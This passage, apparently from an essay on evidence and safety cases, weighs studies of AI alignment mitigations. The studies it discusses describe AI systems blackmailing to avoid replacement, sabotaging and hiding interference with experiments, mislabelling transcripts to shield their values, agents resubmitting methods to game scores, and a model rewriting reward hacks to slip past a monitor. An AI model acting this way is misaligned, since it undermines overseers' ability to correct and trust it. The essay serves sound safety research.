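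The advice also depended partly on the known failure. To generate it, the researchers first gave a model a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They also compared many versions of their training data on the honeypot tests, so those tests influenced the design even though none of their scenarios appeared in the advice. The broader assessment is better evidence that the training generalised.

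Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and fiction about AIs that behave well. A large collection of these lowered the rate on the blackmail test from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks. Those tasks were also meant to make the model less harmful.

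Another experiment tested the researchers' suspicion that Claude 4 had misbehaved partly because its safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and included hardly any tool use. They added descriptions of tools and more varied background instructions to ordinary safety exercises, leaving the users' requests unchanged. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour on the honeypot tests improved somewhat faster. This supports the researchers' explanation in a way that rerunning the blackmail cases could not.

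### An effect that fades with distance

Documents about well-behaved AIs do not always help this much. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports an experiment with *midtraining*, a stage between a model's general training on text and its later training for particular uses.

The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, another on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. They then gave all three the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

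The researchers tested the models on tasks increasingly unlike the documents. The most similar test used the multiple-choice questions from which the documents had been developed. As expected, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst. The difference was smaller on questions based on an AI safety textbook. On five of seven tests of conversation, the two models scored about the same. On the other two, the model trained on good examples was better at avoiding blackmail, but the one trained on bad examples scored higher on concern for human well-being. When the models had to carry out tasks on their own, the average scores of all three versions did not differ significantly.

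On every conversation test, the model midtrained on good examples and the model midtrained on bad examples both did at least as well as the model without midtraining. If OpenAI had compared only good examples with no examples, it might have credited the results to the good behaviour in the documents. Since documents about bad behaviour helped too, the researchers suggest that training on any documents about AI safety may have made the subject more prominent for the model. Developers of the office agent could run a similar check by training one copy on the approved responses to the 35 tasks and another on unsuitable responses to the same tasks.

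OpenAI's and Anthropic's results are compatible because OpenAI used a single collection of documents and deliberately left out safety training, whereas Anthropic followed its documents with training against harmful behaviour. But OpenAI's documents also explained why the AIs chose as they did, so giving reasons in the training data does not guarantee that good behaviour will carry over.

### The same examples, different values

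Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used an experiment about cheese to explain why good examples can teach a model so little about new situations. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents that gave different explanations for the same preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set of documents based the preferences on affordability and the other on a liking for American things. They then trained both models on identical conversations expressing those preferences.

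The first model went on to prefer affordable items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. The cheese conversations were consistent with both sets of values, so a model's answers about cheese could not show which set it had learned. The 35 passes leave the same uncertainty about the office agent.

Li and colleagues also tested their method on a more serious problem, in which a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and can leak information or endanger an employee to prevent this. They trained two openly available Qwen models on documents explaining a set of principles, then on short conversations that followed those principles. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents,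 lowered it only to 48% and 14%, respectively.

The test differed greatly from the short conversations, but the researchers had written the principles with this kind of failure in mind. The principles cover fear of termination and the mistaken belief that a good end justifies any means, which are the motives the test provokes. So the results show that the training carried over to a new setting, but they are weaker evidence that it works on kinds of failure nobody had anticipated.

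With many more training conversations, the method without documents matched the method with documents on one of the two models. Both methods then reduced misbehaviour to nearly zero, and the test could no longer distinguish between them.

The researchers also took a set of five rules and added either explanations of their purpose or a similar amount of text giving more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop the models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with detailed rules. This is some evidence for teaching reasons, but it also shows that a more detailed rulebook can help in situations it does not list.

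### New failures after progress on the old ones

A year after the original blackmail study, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models from several developers for other failures (*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). They wrote scenarios and ran them with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the people and systems that another model deals with. In these simulations, models sabotaged research, helped conceal fraud, gave false labels to another model's behaviour, and coached an employee to disclose confidential information.

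In the sabotage scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. This is a serious failure, but Google's model did not receive Anthropic's mitigation, so the result is not evidence that the mitigation fails to generalize.

The results for Claude are more relevant because Kutasov and colleagues report using their methods in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards. No Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment, but Opus 4.8 blocked or changed it without permission in 5 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13, though both told the team. An office agent that deleted a folder without asking would also have failed, even if it then reported the deletion.

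In the labelling experiment, researchers collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked other models to label whether it had complied. The correct label was always that it had not. The researchers told the labelling models that developers would use this label to train future models not to refuse. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence and left the transcripts unchanged, it gave the wrong label in only 3%. Under the original consequence, it still gave the wrong label in 17% of attempts when it could decline to give one.

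Some of the models wrote that they wanted to protect behaviour they considered morally right. Training a model to reason about ethics might therefore reduce blackmail but make it more willing to override an instruction it dislikes. That is only a possibility, because Lynch and colleagues did not compare versions of Claude with and without the training.

The failures are also a poor measure of how often the models misbehave, because the researchers looked for striking cases and adjusted scenarios while testing particular models. A low rate may mean only that they did not find the scenario most likely to make that model fail. Twenty runs per model are also too few to rule out occasional failures. On Mayo's account, the search is a weak test of the claim that the blackmail mitigation was narrow, because the researchers might have found failures in almost any model. But the failures they found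 are strong evidence against the claim that these models no longer act without authorisation in simulations.

The earlier success may also be less complete than it looked. Lynch and colleagues mention that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Apollo Research and OpenAI had a similar problem when they trained models not to pursue hidden goals.

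### Tests kept back from automated researchers

If AI agents design the mitigations, they can try far more ideas than a human team, and so have far more chances to fit the tests by luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took several precautions against this. (A version on Anthropic's blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.)

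The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattering agreement with users and unsupported factual claims. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small language model. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions. The combined score rewarded improvement on all the benchmarks and fell to zero if the model failed to improve on any one.

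The researchers held back another benchmark for each failure and did not tell the agents about it. It had to involve the same underlying mechanism as the others but use a different setting or different scenarios. In all ten cases, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also improved the model's score on the hidden one. If the methods had no real effect on the hidden benchmarks and scores were as likely to fall as to rise, the chance of all ten improving would be only 1 in 1,024.

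The researchers then compared the leading methods on the hidden benchmark and chose the best for each failure. Because they had now used the hidden benchmark to choose methods, they also tested the chosen methods on Petri, which they had not used for selection. The chosen methods did better than no training on almost every failure and at almost every length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

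Each winning score on the visible benchmarks was the best of roughly 150, so these scores are biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison also favours the automated researchers because the human researchers could not test and revise an idea before submitting it.

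Some agents tried to exploit the noise. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One such attempt ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, but none became the final method.

In the most informative experiment, a team of agents tried to stop a model from following instructions hidden in material it was processing, and saw scores from only one benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two benchmarks the team had not seen, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. The researchers repeated the experiment with three larger teams defending against requests designed to get past a model's refusals, and again found almost no improvement on benchmarks the teams had not used. Safeguards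 that developers check only against known attacks have often failed against new ones.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether methods that scored better on the visible benchmarks also did better in Petri. For two kinds of failure, they ranked the methods by their visible scores and tested four from different points in the ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Failure | No training | Bottom of ranking | 10th percentile | Middle | Top |
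|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Following hidden instructions | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking did much better in Petri than those at the bottom, but the top methods did little or no better than the middle ones. The last improvements on the visible benchmarks may have been specific to those benchmarks, or these small models may not have been able to become much safer with so little training. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell which explanation is right.

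The mitigations may also have made the models worse in other ways. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. The models' instruction-following scores fell after all ten chosen methods, by roughly 10 to 12 points in half the cases. These drops were within the margin of error, but it is suspicious that all ten scores fell. The same concern applies to the office agent's 960 successful tasks.

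In a further trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to nearly the same safety score as the released model. But the agent used Petri results to choose the training data, so a Petri score is weaker evidence here than in the main experiment, where Petri was not used to design the training.

### What the studies support

The five studies did not all test the same claim, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one claim for a result on another.

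| Study | Cases close to the design | New tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Large falls on honeypot tests | Advice carried over to a broader assessment; training close to the test did not | No direct test |
| OpenAI | Clear effect | Mixed in conversation; no average effect when the model acted alone | No clear benefit on replayed user conversations |
| Li and colleagues | Identical examples taught different values | Large falls in a new setting, for an anticipated failure | No direct test |
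| Lynch and colleagues | Did not test the training directly | Found further failures in simulations | No direct test |
| Chen and colleagues | Improvement on all ten failures | Improvement on all ten hidden benchmarks and most Petri tests | No direct test |

OpenAI came closest to testing real use when it had each model write the next reply in anonymised ChatGPT conversations that tended to lead to deception. The models trained on good and bad examples scored about the same. But OpenAI had selected these conversations because they were difficult, and no users answered the new replies, so even this test shows little about how often a model would deceive people in ordinary use.

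None of the studies directly supports the claim about real use. For the claim about new tests, they suggest that a developer should ask how the new tests differ from the old ones. A test with a different kind of task is harder than one with only a different scenario, and a test with a different kind of failure is harder still. Most of the successes are on the first two types of test.

### Which view fits the results

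The results are mixed for the strict view that evidence used to design a mitigation cannot help confirm that it works. The single-benchmark experiment seems to support this view strongly. A method closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark used to build it, but that result was almost no help in predicting its performance on the other benchmarks. The Petri results count against the strict view, because scores on the benchmarks used in design helped predict how a method would do on a fresh test, at least between the bottom and the middle of the ranking.

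Worrall's version does better because it depends on what evidence the developers needed to design the mitigation. Kutasov and colleagues needed only a general description of the behaviour, not the blackmail transcripts, to write advice about ethical problems. The improvement on the honeypot tests therefore gives some unconditional support to teaching principles, though less than it would if the researchers had not used those tests to compare versions of their data.

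I think the Bayesian and severity views best explain both findings. A narrow patch can easily raise one score, so a high score on one benchmark is weak evidence that the fix is general. Such a patch is less likely to raise scores on five different benchmarks, so improvement on all five is better evidence, even if the agents used every score. But nobody wrote down in advance how likely a narrow patch was to succeed on each set of benchmarks, so both views explain these results only after the fact.

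Maher's view also fits these results, if reliability is a property of the training method rather than the team. The same researchers at Anthropic produced training that carried over and training that did not. A reviewer who knew only that they had built a successful mitigation before would not know whether their next one would carry over.

### An experiment to separate the views

Chen and colleagues' set-up could provide a better test. Suppose there are five benchmarks for one kind of failure, and ten teams of agents each design a mitigation using a different set of three. Six teams then design with any given benchmark, and it serves as a fresh test of the other four teams' mitigations. A sixth benchmark, which no team uses, measures how well all ten mitigations work beyond those five.

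On the strict view, a team's score on a benchmark should help predict its result on the sixth test only if the team did not use that benchmark. If scores on benchmarks the team used also help, the strict view is wrong about mitigations of this kind, and the difference in accuracy between predictions from used and unused benchmarks shows how much information the scores lose through use. Ten teams would be too few for a precise answer, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment on many kinds of failure.

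They could also ask reviewers to forecast the results on the sixth test. One group would see only the scores, and another would also see the training data and the full record of revisions. Half of each group would learn which benchmarks the team had used. If Maher and other weak predictivists are right, knowing the benchmarks should improve the first group's forecasts much more than the second's, because the second group can judge the method directly. If it improved both groups' forecasts equally, that would be some evidence for White's view that successful prediction keeps part of its value even for well-informed people.

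Separating the Bayesian view from Mayo's would be harder. The researchers could tell some reviewers how often similar mitigations had worked before and see whether those reviewers made better forecasts. If they did, prior probabilities would be useful for forecasting. Mayo could accept this and still maintain that forecasting whether a mitigation will work is different from assessing how well it has been tested.

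To test the claim about real use, the company would need to run the agents in real offices. It could randomly assign each task to the original agent or the one with the mitigation, and have a person approve every outgoing message and deletion. The approvals would prevent most of the harm, and the company could still count how often each agent tried to do something its user had not authorised. If the mitigation lowered that rate from 4% to 1%, about 420 tasks for each agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided that failures on different tasks were independent.

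## Whether a test still counts once a model has been trained on it or can recognise it

When a model fails a safety test, its developers can get a model that passes either by training the failed one further or by discarding it and training another in a different way. Since March 2025, alignment researchers have argued over a simple calculation which suggests that a pass is much stronger evidence of safety if the developers discarded the models that failed.

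### Discarding a failed model or training it until it passes

Suppose a company has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that reliably does what its developers intend, but only one idea in ten works. It has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The company picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the company throws it away and picks another idea. For the first model that passes:

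odds of alignment before the test = 10 to 90

likelihood ratio of a pass = 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

odds after a pass = 90 to 90, a probability of 50%

Counting models gives the same answer. Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned, and 9 from each group pass. The company draws from these 18, half of which are aligned. On average, it has to train between five and six models to get one that passes.

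Now suppose that the company makes the test part of the training and rewards the model for passing until it does. If a misaligned model can learn to pass through a small change that leaves it misaligned, all 100 models end up passing:

likelihood ratio of a pass = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

odds after a pass = 10 to 90, a probability of 10%

This result assumes that passing is much easier to learn than alignment. If the training instead made half of the misaligned models aligned, 55 of the 100 would be aligned, and training on the test would do slightly better than discarding. We cannot tell from the arithmetic alone which of these happens. Anthropic's honeypot training, which reduced misbehaviour on similar tests but not on a broader assessment, suggests that the assumption is sometimes correct.

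An experiment in Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview also shows that repeated attempts can make a test less reliable. Anthropic uses a monitor to detect reward hacks, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The company took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still flagged every hack often enough for Anthropic to treat it as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard for the monitor, because the company does not train its models against it.

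The developers of the office agent revised one mitigation until it passed, which resembles training against the test. They could instead have discarded each failed mitigation and started on an unrelated one without looking at which tasks had gone wrong. Most teams do something in between, using earlier scores to choose the next idea. This usually causes overfitting much more slowly than training the weights directly to pass the test.

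### A low base rate and a shared cause of failure

Discarding failures does not help much if few ideas work and the test is weak. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%. Passing all five of a set of such tests would raise the probability to 24% if their errors were independent, but five tests that one team built in one simulator would probably miss some of the same problems.

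The 50% figure also assumes that each idea works or fails independently of the others. Ideas from one research community may have a lot in common, so perhaps most of them work if alignment is easy and almost none do if it is hard. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Each failed model is then evidence against all the remaining ideas.

| First model to pass | Probability that it is aligned if ideas work independently | Probability if all ideas work or none do |
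|---|---|---|
| The first one trained | 50% | 50% |
| The second | 50% | 10% |
| The third | 50% | 1.2% |

A reviewer therefore needs to know how many models the company discarded. Mayo would want this number for any search, because even if every idea were bad, with a one-in-ten chance of passing, twenty attempts would produce at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. A Bayesian who is sure that one idea in ten works can ignore the number, but nobody knows the success rate of a list of training ideas.

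### When to spend a signal on training

One reply to the calculation is that developers train on signs of alignment all the time. Examples of honest answers are such a sign, and so are ratings from people who prefer helpful behaviour. A company that refused to train on anything connected with alignment would have no way of producing it. So it has to decide which signals to use for training and which to keep for measurement. For either choice:

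odds of alignment after a pass = odds that the training produces × likelihood ratio of the test after that training

Training on a signal usually lowers its likelihood ratio as a test, but it may also produce more aligned models. Suppose training makes the test worthless, with a ratio of 1, but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. A model that passes is then 60% likely to be aligned, compared with 50% if we had instead discarded the models that failed. If the share rises only to 30%, discarding is better unless the test keeps enough of its value. With a ratio of 3, for example, a model that passes would be 56% likely to be aligned.

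A company that can afford only one full training run cannot discard five models, so it should care most about whether the first one is aligned. A signal may also do the most good early in training, before a model's tendencies have settled. Asking a finished model whether it is aligned is a poor test, so the company would lose little by using that question in training.

Some signals do harm when developers train on them. If a score penalises a model for admitting mistakes, an honest model that reports its small errors will score lower than a dishonest one that reports none. The likelihood ratio can then fall below 1, so a pass becomes evidence against alignment.

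A good test may be most useful on cheap trial models, where it can show which training ideas to drop. If the company could use it to eliminate half of the bad ideas, 10 of the remaining 55 would work, and a model that passed the test would be 67% likely to be aligned. This assumes the test stays as accurate for the remaining ideas, but some of them may have survived because they produce models that pass it without being aligned.

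The reply is right that keeping every test out of training is not always best. But a company that trains on a signal to try to make its models more aligned must use a different signal to check whether it succeeded.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. In a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted at length in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI discarded this version but hopes to train new ones from the same base model. If the new training includes those tests or close copies of them, a better score will be weaker evidence of improved alignment than if OpenAI keeps them out.

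### Evidence that got into training by accident

A developer can also make a test less reliable without meaning to. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, in a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs that the model intends to misbehave. If training rewards the model for how this reasoning looks, the reasoning becomes less reliable as evidence, so developers try not to score it during training.

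According to Anthropic's risk report, a technical error gave the code that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved office tasks, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and a small set of problems in science, engineering and mathematics. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is uncertain how much the error changed the final model's reasoning but thinks some effect is plausible.

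In 2026, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* listed this incident with two earlier ones ("CoT" means chain of thought). A separate error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood, an AI safety research group, argues that a company cannot trust its safety assessments if it does not know which evidence its training has affected.

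Redwood thinks that someone who read 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have found the larger error. If 8% of the examples were faulty, the chance that at least one would appear among the 100 is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.9998

For an error affecting 0.01% of examples, the chance is only about 1%. An automated check could cover far more examples by changing only the reasoning in each and testing whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a process for catching most such errors would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up, though it admits to guessing about what happened inside the company. It also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on the chain of thought, so the incidents weaken the assessment's conclusions less than they might have.

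Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake of grading a model's chain of thought during RL. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that the company had made this mistake in training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI had a policy against the practice and discovered the breaches with a new automated system. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

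Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the evidence on whether OpenAI did damage by accidentally grading models' reasoning during training. The graders, models that score other models' work, gave similar rewards whether or not they saw the reasoning. OpenAI's measure of how much the reasoning reveals also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer thought these results removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused him. The results would probably have exposed a large effect but could easily have missed a rare one, so they are a severe test only of the claim that the damage was not large. He also points out that they would not persuade a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

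OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI already had a similar policy when the accidents happened, so the automated search for breaches may matter more than the rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company evaluates how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment.

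### Keeping three sets of evidence apart

Anthropic also tries to separate the evidence it uses to find a problem from what it uses to fix it. Its audits and its monitoring of training and real use serve as a held-out test. When they reveal a problem, the company builds a small fixed evaluation that recreates it and tests mitigations there. The training data for the mitigation comes from a third source. For the office agent, developers might notice in real use that it had deleted a folder, build a simulated deletion task to compare mitigations, and train the agent on requests to change other people's calendars. They would then watch for deletions in real use.

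During early internal use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw the model exceed its permissions and take destructive shortcuts. Anthropic then added training environments that penalise this behaviour, but did not copy the settings where the problems had occurred or adjust the environments to improve any evaluation score. Anthropic argues that if later versions behave better in those settings, the training must have generalised.

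Anthropic concludes that there is a low risk that Mythos Preview has overfitted its alignment evaluations. The separation does make overfitting less likely, but Anthropic is judging its own work. The monitor can also become less reliable even if no model is ever trained against it. If staff keep the mitigations after which it stops flagging problems and drop the others, they may slowly select for failures that it misses.

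Outsiders can check this sort of separation only if they can see the training records. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to give four organisations access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this access can include training data and saved versions of models. One of the four, Apollo Research, studies whether models covertly work against their developers. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the claims Apollo will assess, including that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

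### Training models not to scheme

Apollo Research and OpenAI had already worked together on a mitigation and evaluated it with an unusually thorough set of fresh tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. The researchers measured it by counting *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

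Researchers trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles prohibit covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and refer unclear cases to a human. The researchers hoped a model that reasoned from principles would behave well in situations the training had not included.

To find out, they used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments in total. Different researchers had built these independently of the training environments, using different methods and with different uses of the models in mind. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, about a thirtyfold reduction in each case, but a few serious failures remained.

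The improvement was much smaller on a separate set of conversations that OpenAI considers representative of real use, where the rate of deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured the two reductions differently, so they are not directly comparable, and it does not fully understand why this one was smaller.

One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. After the training, the models were more likely to reason that they were in an evaluation. The researchers tested whether this mattered by editing the chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed the reasoning about being evaluated, and less common when they inserted such reasoning. Recognising a test therefore makes these models behave better, and some of the fall in covert actions may not carry over to real use. (Ordinary training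 to make models more capable also increased their awareness, so the anti-scheming training was not the only cause.)

Test awareness could explain the whole fall in covert action only if the model recognised almost every test. A model that took covert action in 13% of the runs it thought were real, and in none that it recognised as tests, would have to recognise about 97% of the tests to score 0.4%. So the training probably did reduce scheming, unless almost all of the environments were easy to recognise. How much it reduced scheming outside tests is uncertain.

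### New tasks that still look like tests

Philosophers who defined fresh evidence were mostly thinking about things like planets and light, which behave the same whether or not someone is testing a theory about them. Use-novelty gives less protection with an AI model, which may recognise a case as a test even when the case is new to both the model and its developers.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a well-known example of a system that did the right thing for the wrong reason. Researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin. It would have passed any number of new levels with the coin in the usual place, and only moving the coin could expose the problem.

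New tasks from the office simulator may be like new levels with the coin still on the right. If so, as in the earlier Bayesian calculation, passing more of them would not help distinguish an agent that is safe in real offices from one that is safe only in simulated ones.

Even partial recognition can greatly weaken a test. The earlier example had 300 new tasks without a failure, which gave the claim that the failure rate is below 1% a severity of 0.95. Suppose that the agent recognises 285 of them as tests and never misbehaves on those. Only the other 15 could reveal how it behaves when it thinks a task is real. If it fails on 1% of such tasks, the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

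1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14

Even at the original failure rate of 4%, the test would miss the problem more than half the time.

OpenAI states that models' recognition of tests has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, citing work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its own o3. Developers cannot measure this recognition just by reading what a model writes. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that examine a model's internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, without writing this down, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further progress, but a threshold based only on written reasoning could miss many of these cases.

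### Experiments that could settle it

The argument about training on a test depends on how many aligned models the training produces and how well the test works afterwards, and both sides have so far only assumed these numbers. Researchers could measure both in small models by planting a known fault, such as deleting files whenever a certain client is mentioned, and then trying to remove it with a range of training methods. In one group they would discard the models that failed the test, and in the other they would train the models on the test until they passed. Since the researchers know the fault's trigger, they could check which passing models still have it. If the original figures are right, about 10 of 20 passing models in the discarding group would be free of the fault, compared with 2 of 20 in the other. Getting 20 passes by discarding would take about 111 training runs. Natural faults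 may be harder or easier to remove than planted ones, so the experiment would need repeating with faults that researchers have found in real models.

For evaluation awareness, the developers of the office agent could run the same tasks with and without suppressing the agent's recognition of tests. These invented failure rates show what they might find:

| Version of the agent | Recognition left alone | Recognition suppressed |
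|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 4% | 5% |
| Mitigation that works generally | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Mitigation that works only in recognised tests | 0.5% | 5% |

The two mitigations look identical when the agent can recognise tests, but if the developers suppress that recognition, 300 tasks would produce about 2 failures for the general mitigation and 15 for the one that depends on recognition. Suppressing recognition means interfering with the agent's reasoning or internal activity, which might itself cause failures, so the developers should also try a random interference of the same strength. They could then compare the results with those from the supervised trial in real offices suggested earlier. If the agent attempts unauthorised actions at about the same low rate in all these conditions, its good behaviour probably does not depend on recognising a test.

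## How safety cases weigh evidence used in design

The company has to decide whether its reruns, fresh tests and trials together justify releasing the office agent. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power face similar decisions and often set out their reasons in a safety case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the modern form to the 1970s, when safety cases began to require an argument explaining how a system's design and the checks on it combine to make it safe.

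### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is structured as a tree. The main claim is at the top, for example that the agent takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1% of tasks in real offices. Below it are narrower claims meant to establish it together: the failure rate on new simulated tasks is below 1%, the simulated tasks resemble real ones, and the agent behaves the same way when it thinks a task is real. The evidence is at the bottom, and each link between levels has a short argument for why the lower items support the higher one.

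Bloomfield and Rushby want each step between claims to be deductive, so that the lower claims guarantee the higher one. This usually means adding a side claim to close a gap, and the side claim needs evidence of its own. If the developers cite 300 clean tasks in support of a low failure rate, one side claim should be that nobody used those tasks to build or adjust the mitigation. If this side claim is false, the 300 results are still genuine, but they no longer support the low failure rate in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of doubt an undercutting *defeater*. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false, such as an unauthorised deletion during a trial.

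Design evidence also belongs in the tree. The 35 failures that the developers studied show what can go wrong, and a safety case would be worse without them. The 35 passes support the claim about recorded failures, which most reviewers would want established before looking at anything else.

That claim becomes a problem when it is used in place of a broader one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard step called substitution, which replaces a claim with a similar one that is easier to check. The step needs a side claim to justify it. The developers made a substitution without a side claim when they wrote "The mitigation works" in the release notes, because they had checked 35 tasks but were writing about the agent in general.

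### Measuring the weight of evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's method, also called Assurance 2.0, borrows its way of weighing evidence from Bayesian philosophers. It does not ask only how probable a claim is once the evidence is in, since the claim may have been probable already. Barrett and colleagues give two measures of the change, named after John Maynard Keynes and Ellery Eells:

Keynes = log (probability of claim with the evidence ÷ probability of claim without it)

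Eells = probability of claim with the evidence − probability of claim without it

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to compare how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and if it is false. I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War, used the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure that runs from −1 to 1:

Good = log (probability of evidence if claim true ÷ probability of evidence if claim false)

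Kemeny–Oppenheim = (probability if true − probability if false) ÷ (probability if true + probability if false)

The values below for the last two measures use the probabilities from the earlier Bayesian calculation, in which the mitigation is either a general fix or a narrow patch. Good's measure is in bits, so each bit doubles the odds.

| Evidence that the mitigation is a general fix | Probability if it is | Probability if it is a patch | Good | Kemeny–Oppenheim |
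|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 passes after repeated revision | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 passes at the first attempt | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 unread cases pass | 1 | 0.03 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 5 unread cases pass, but the failures rarely recur anyway | 1 | 0.82 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

These two measures do not depend on the prior. A sceptic with a prior of 0.01 and a developer with a prior of 0.60 can both accept 0.94 for the 5 unread cases. They would disagree on Eells's measure, because the sceptic's confidence rises by 0.23 and the developer's by 0.38. A reviewer who wants to assess the evidence separately from the developers' optimism should therefore use one of the measures in the table.

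The score depends on the claim. Suppose each of the 35 recorded failures recurs in 20% of runs and the developers tried twenty versions of the mitigation. Even if all twenty were useless, the chance that at least one would pass all 35 tasks is less than 0.01. The passes therefore score about 0.98 for the claim that the mitigation has some effect on the recorded failures, but 0 for the claim that it is general.

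A safety case usually combines several pieces of evidence, and Barrett and colleagues give a formula for what a second piece adds to a first:

factor by which the claim's probability rises = probability of second evidence if claim true, given the first ÷ probability of second evidence, given the first

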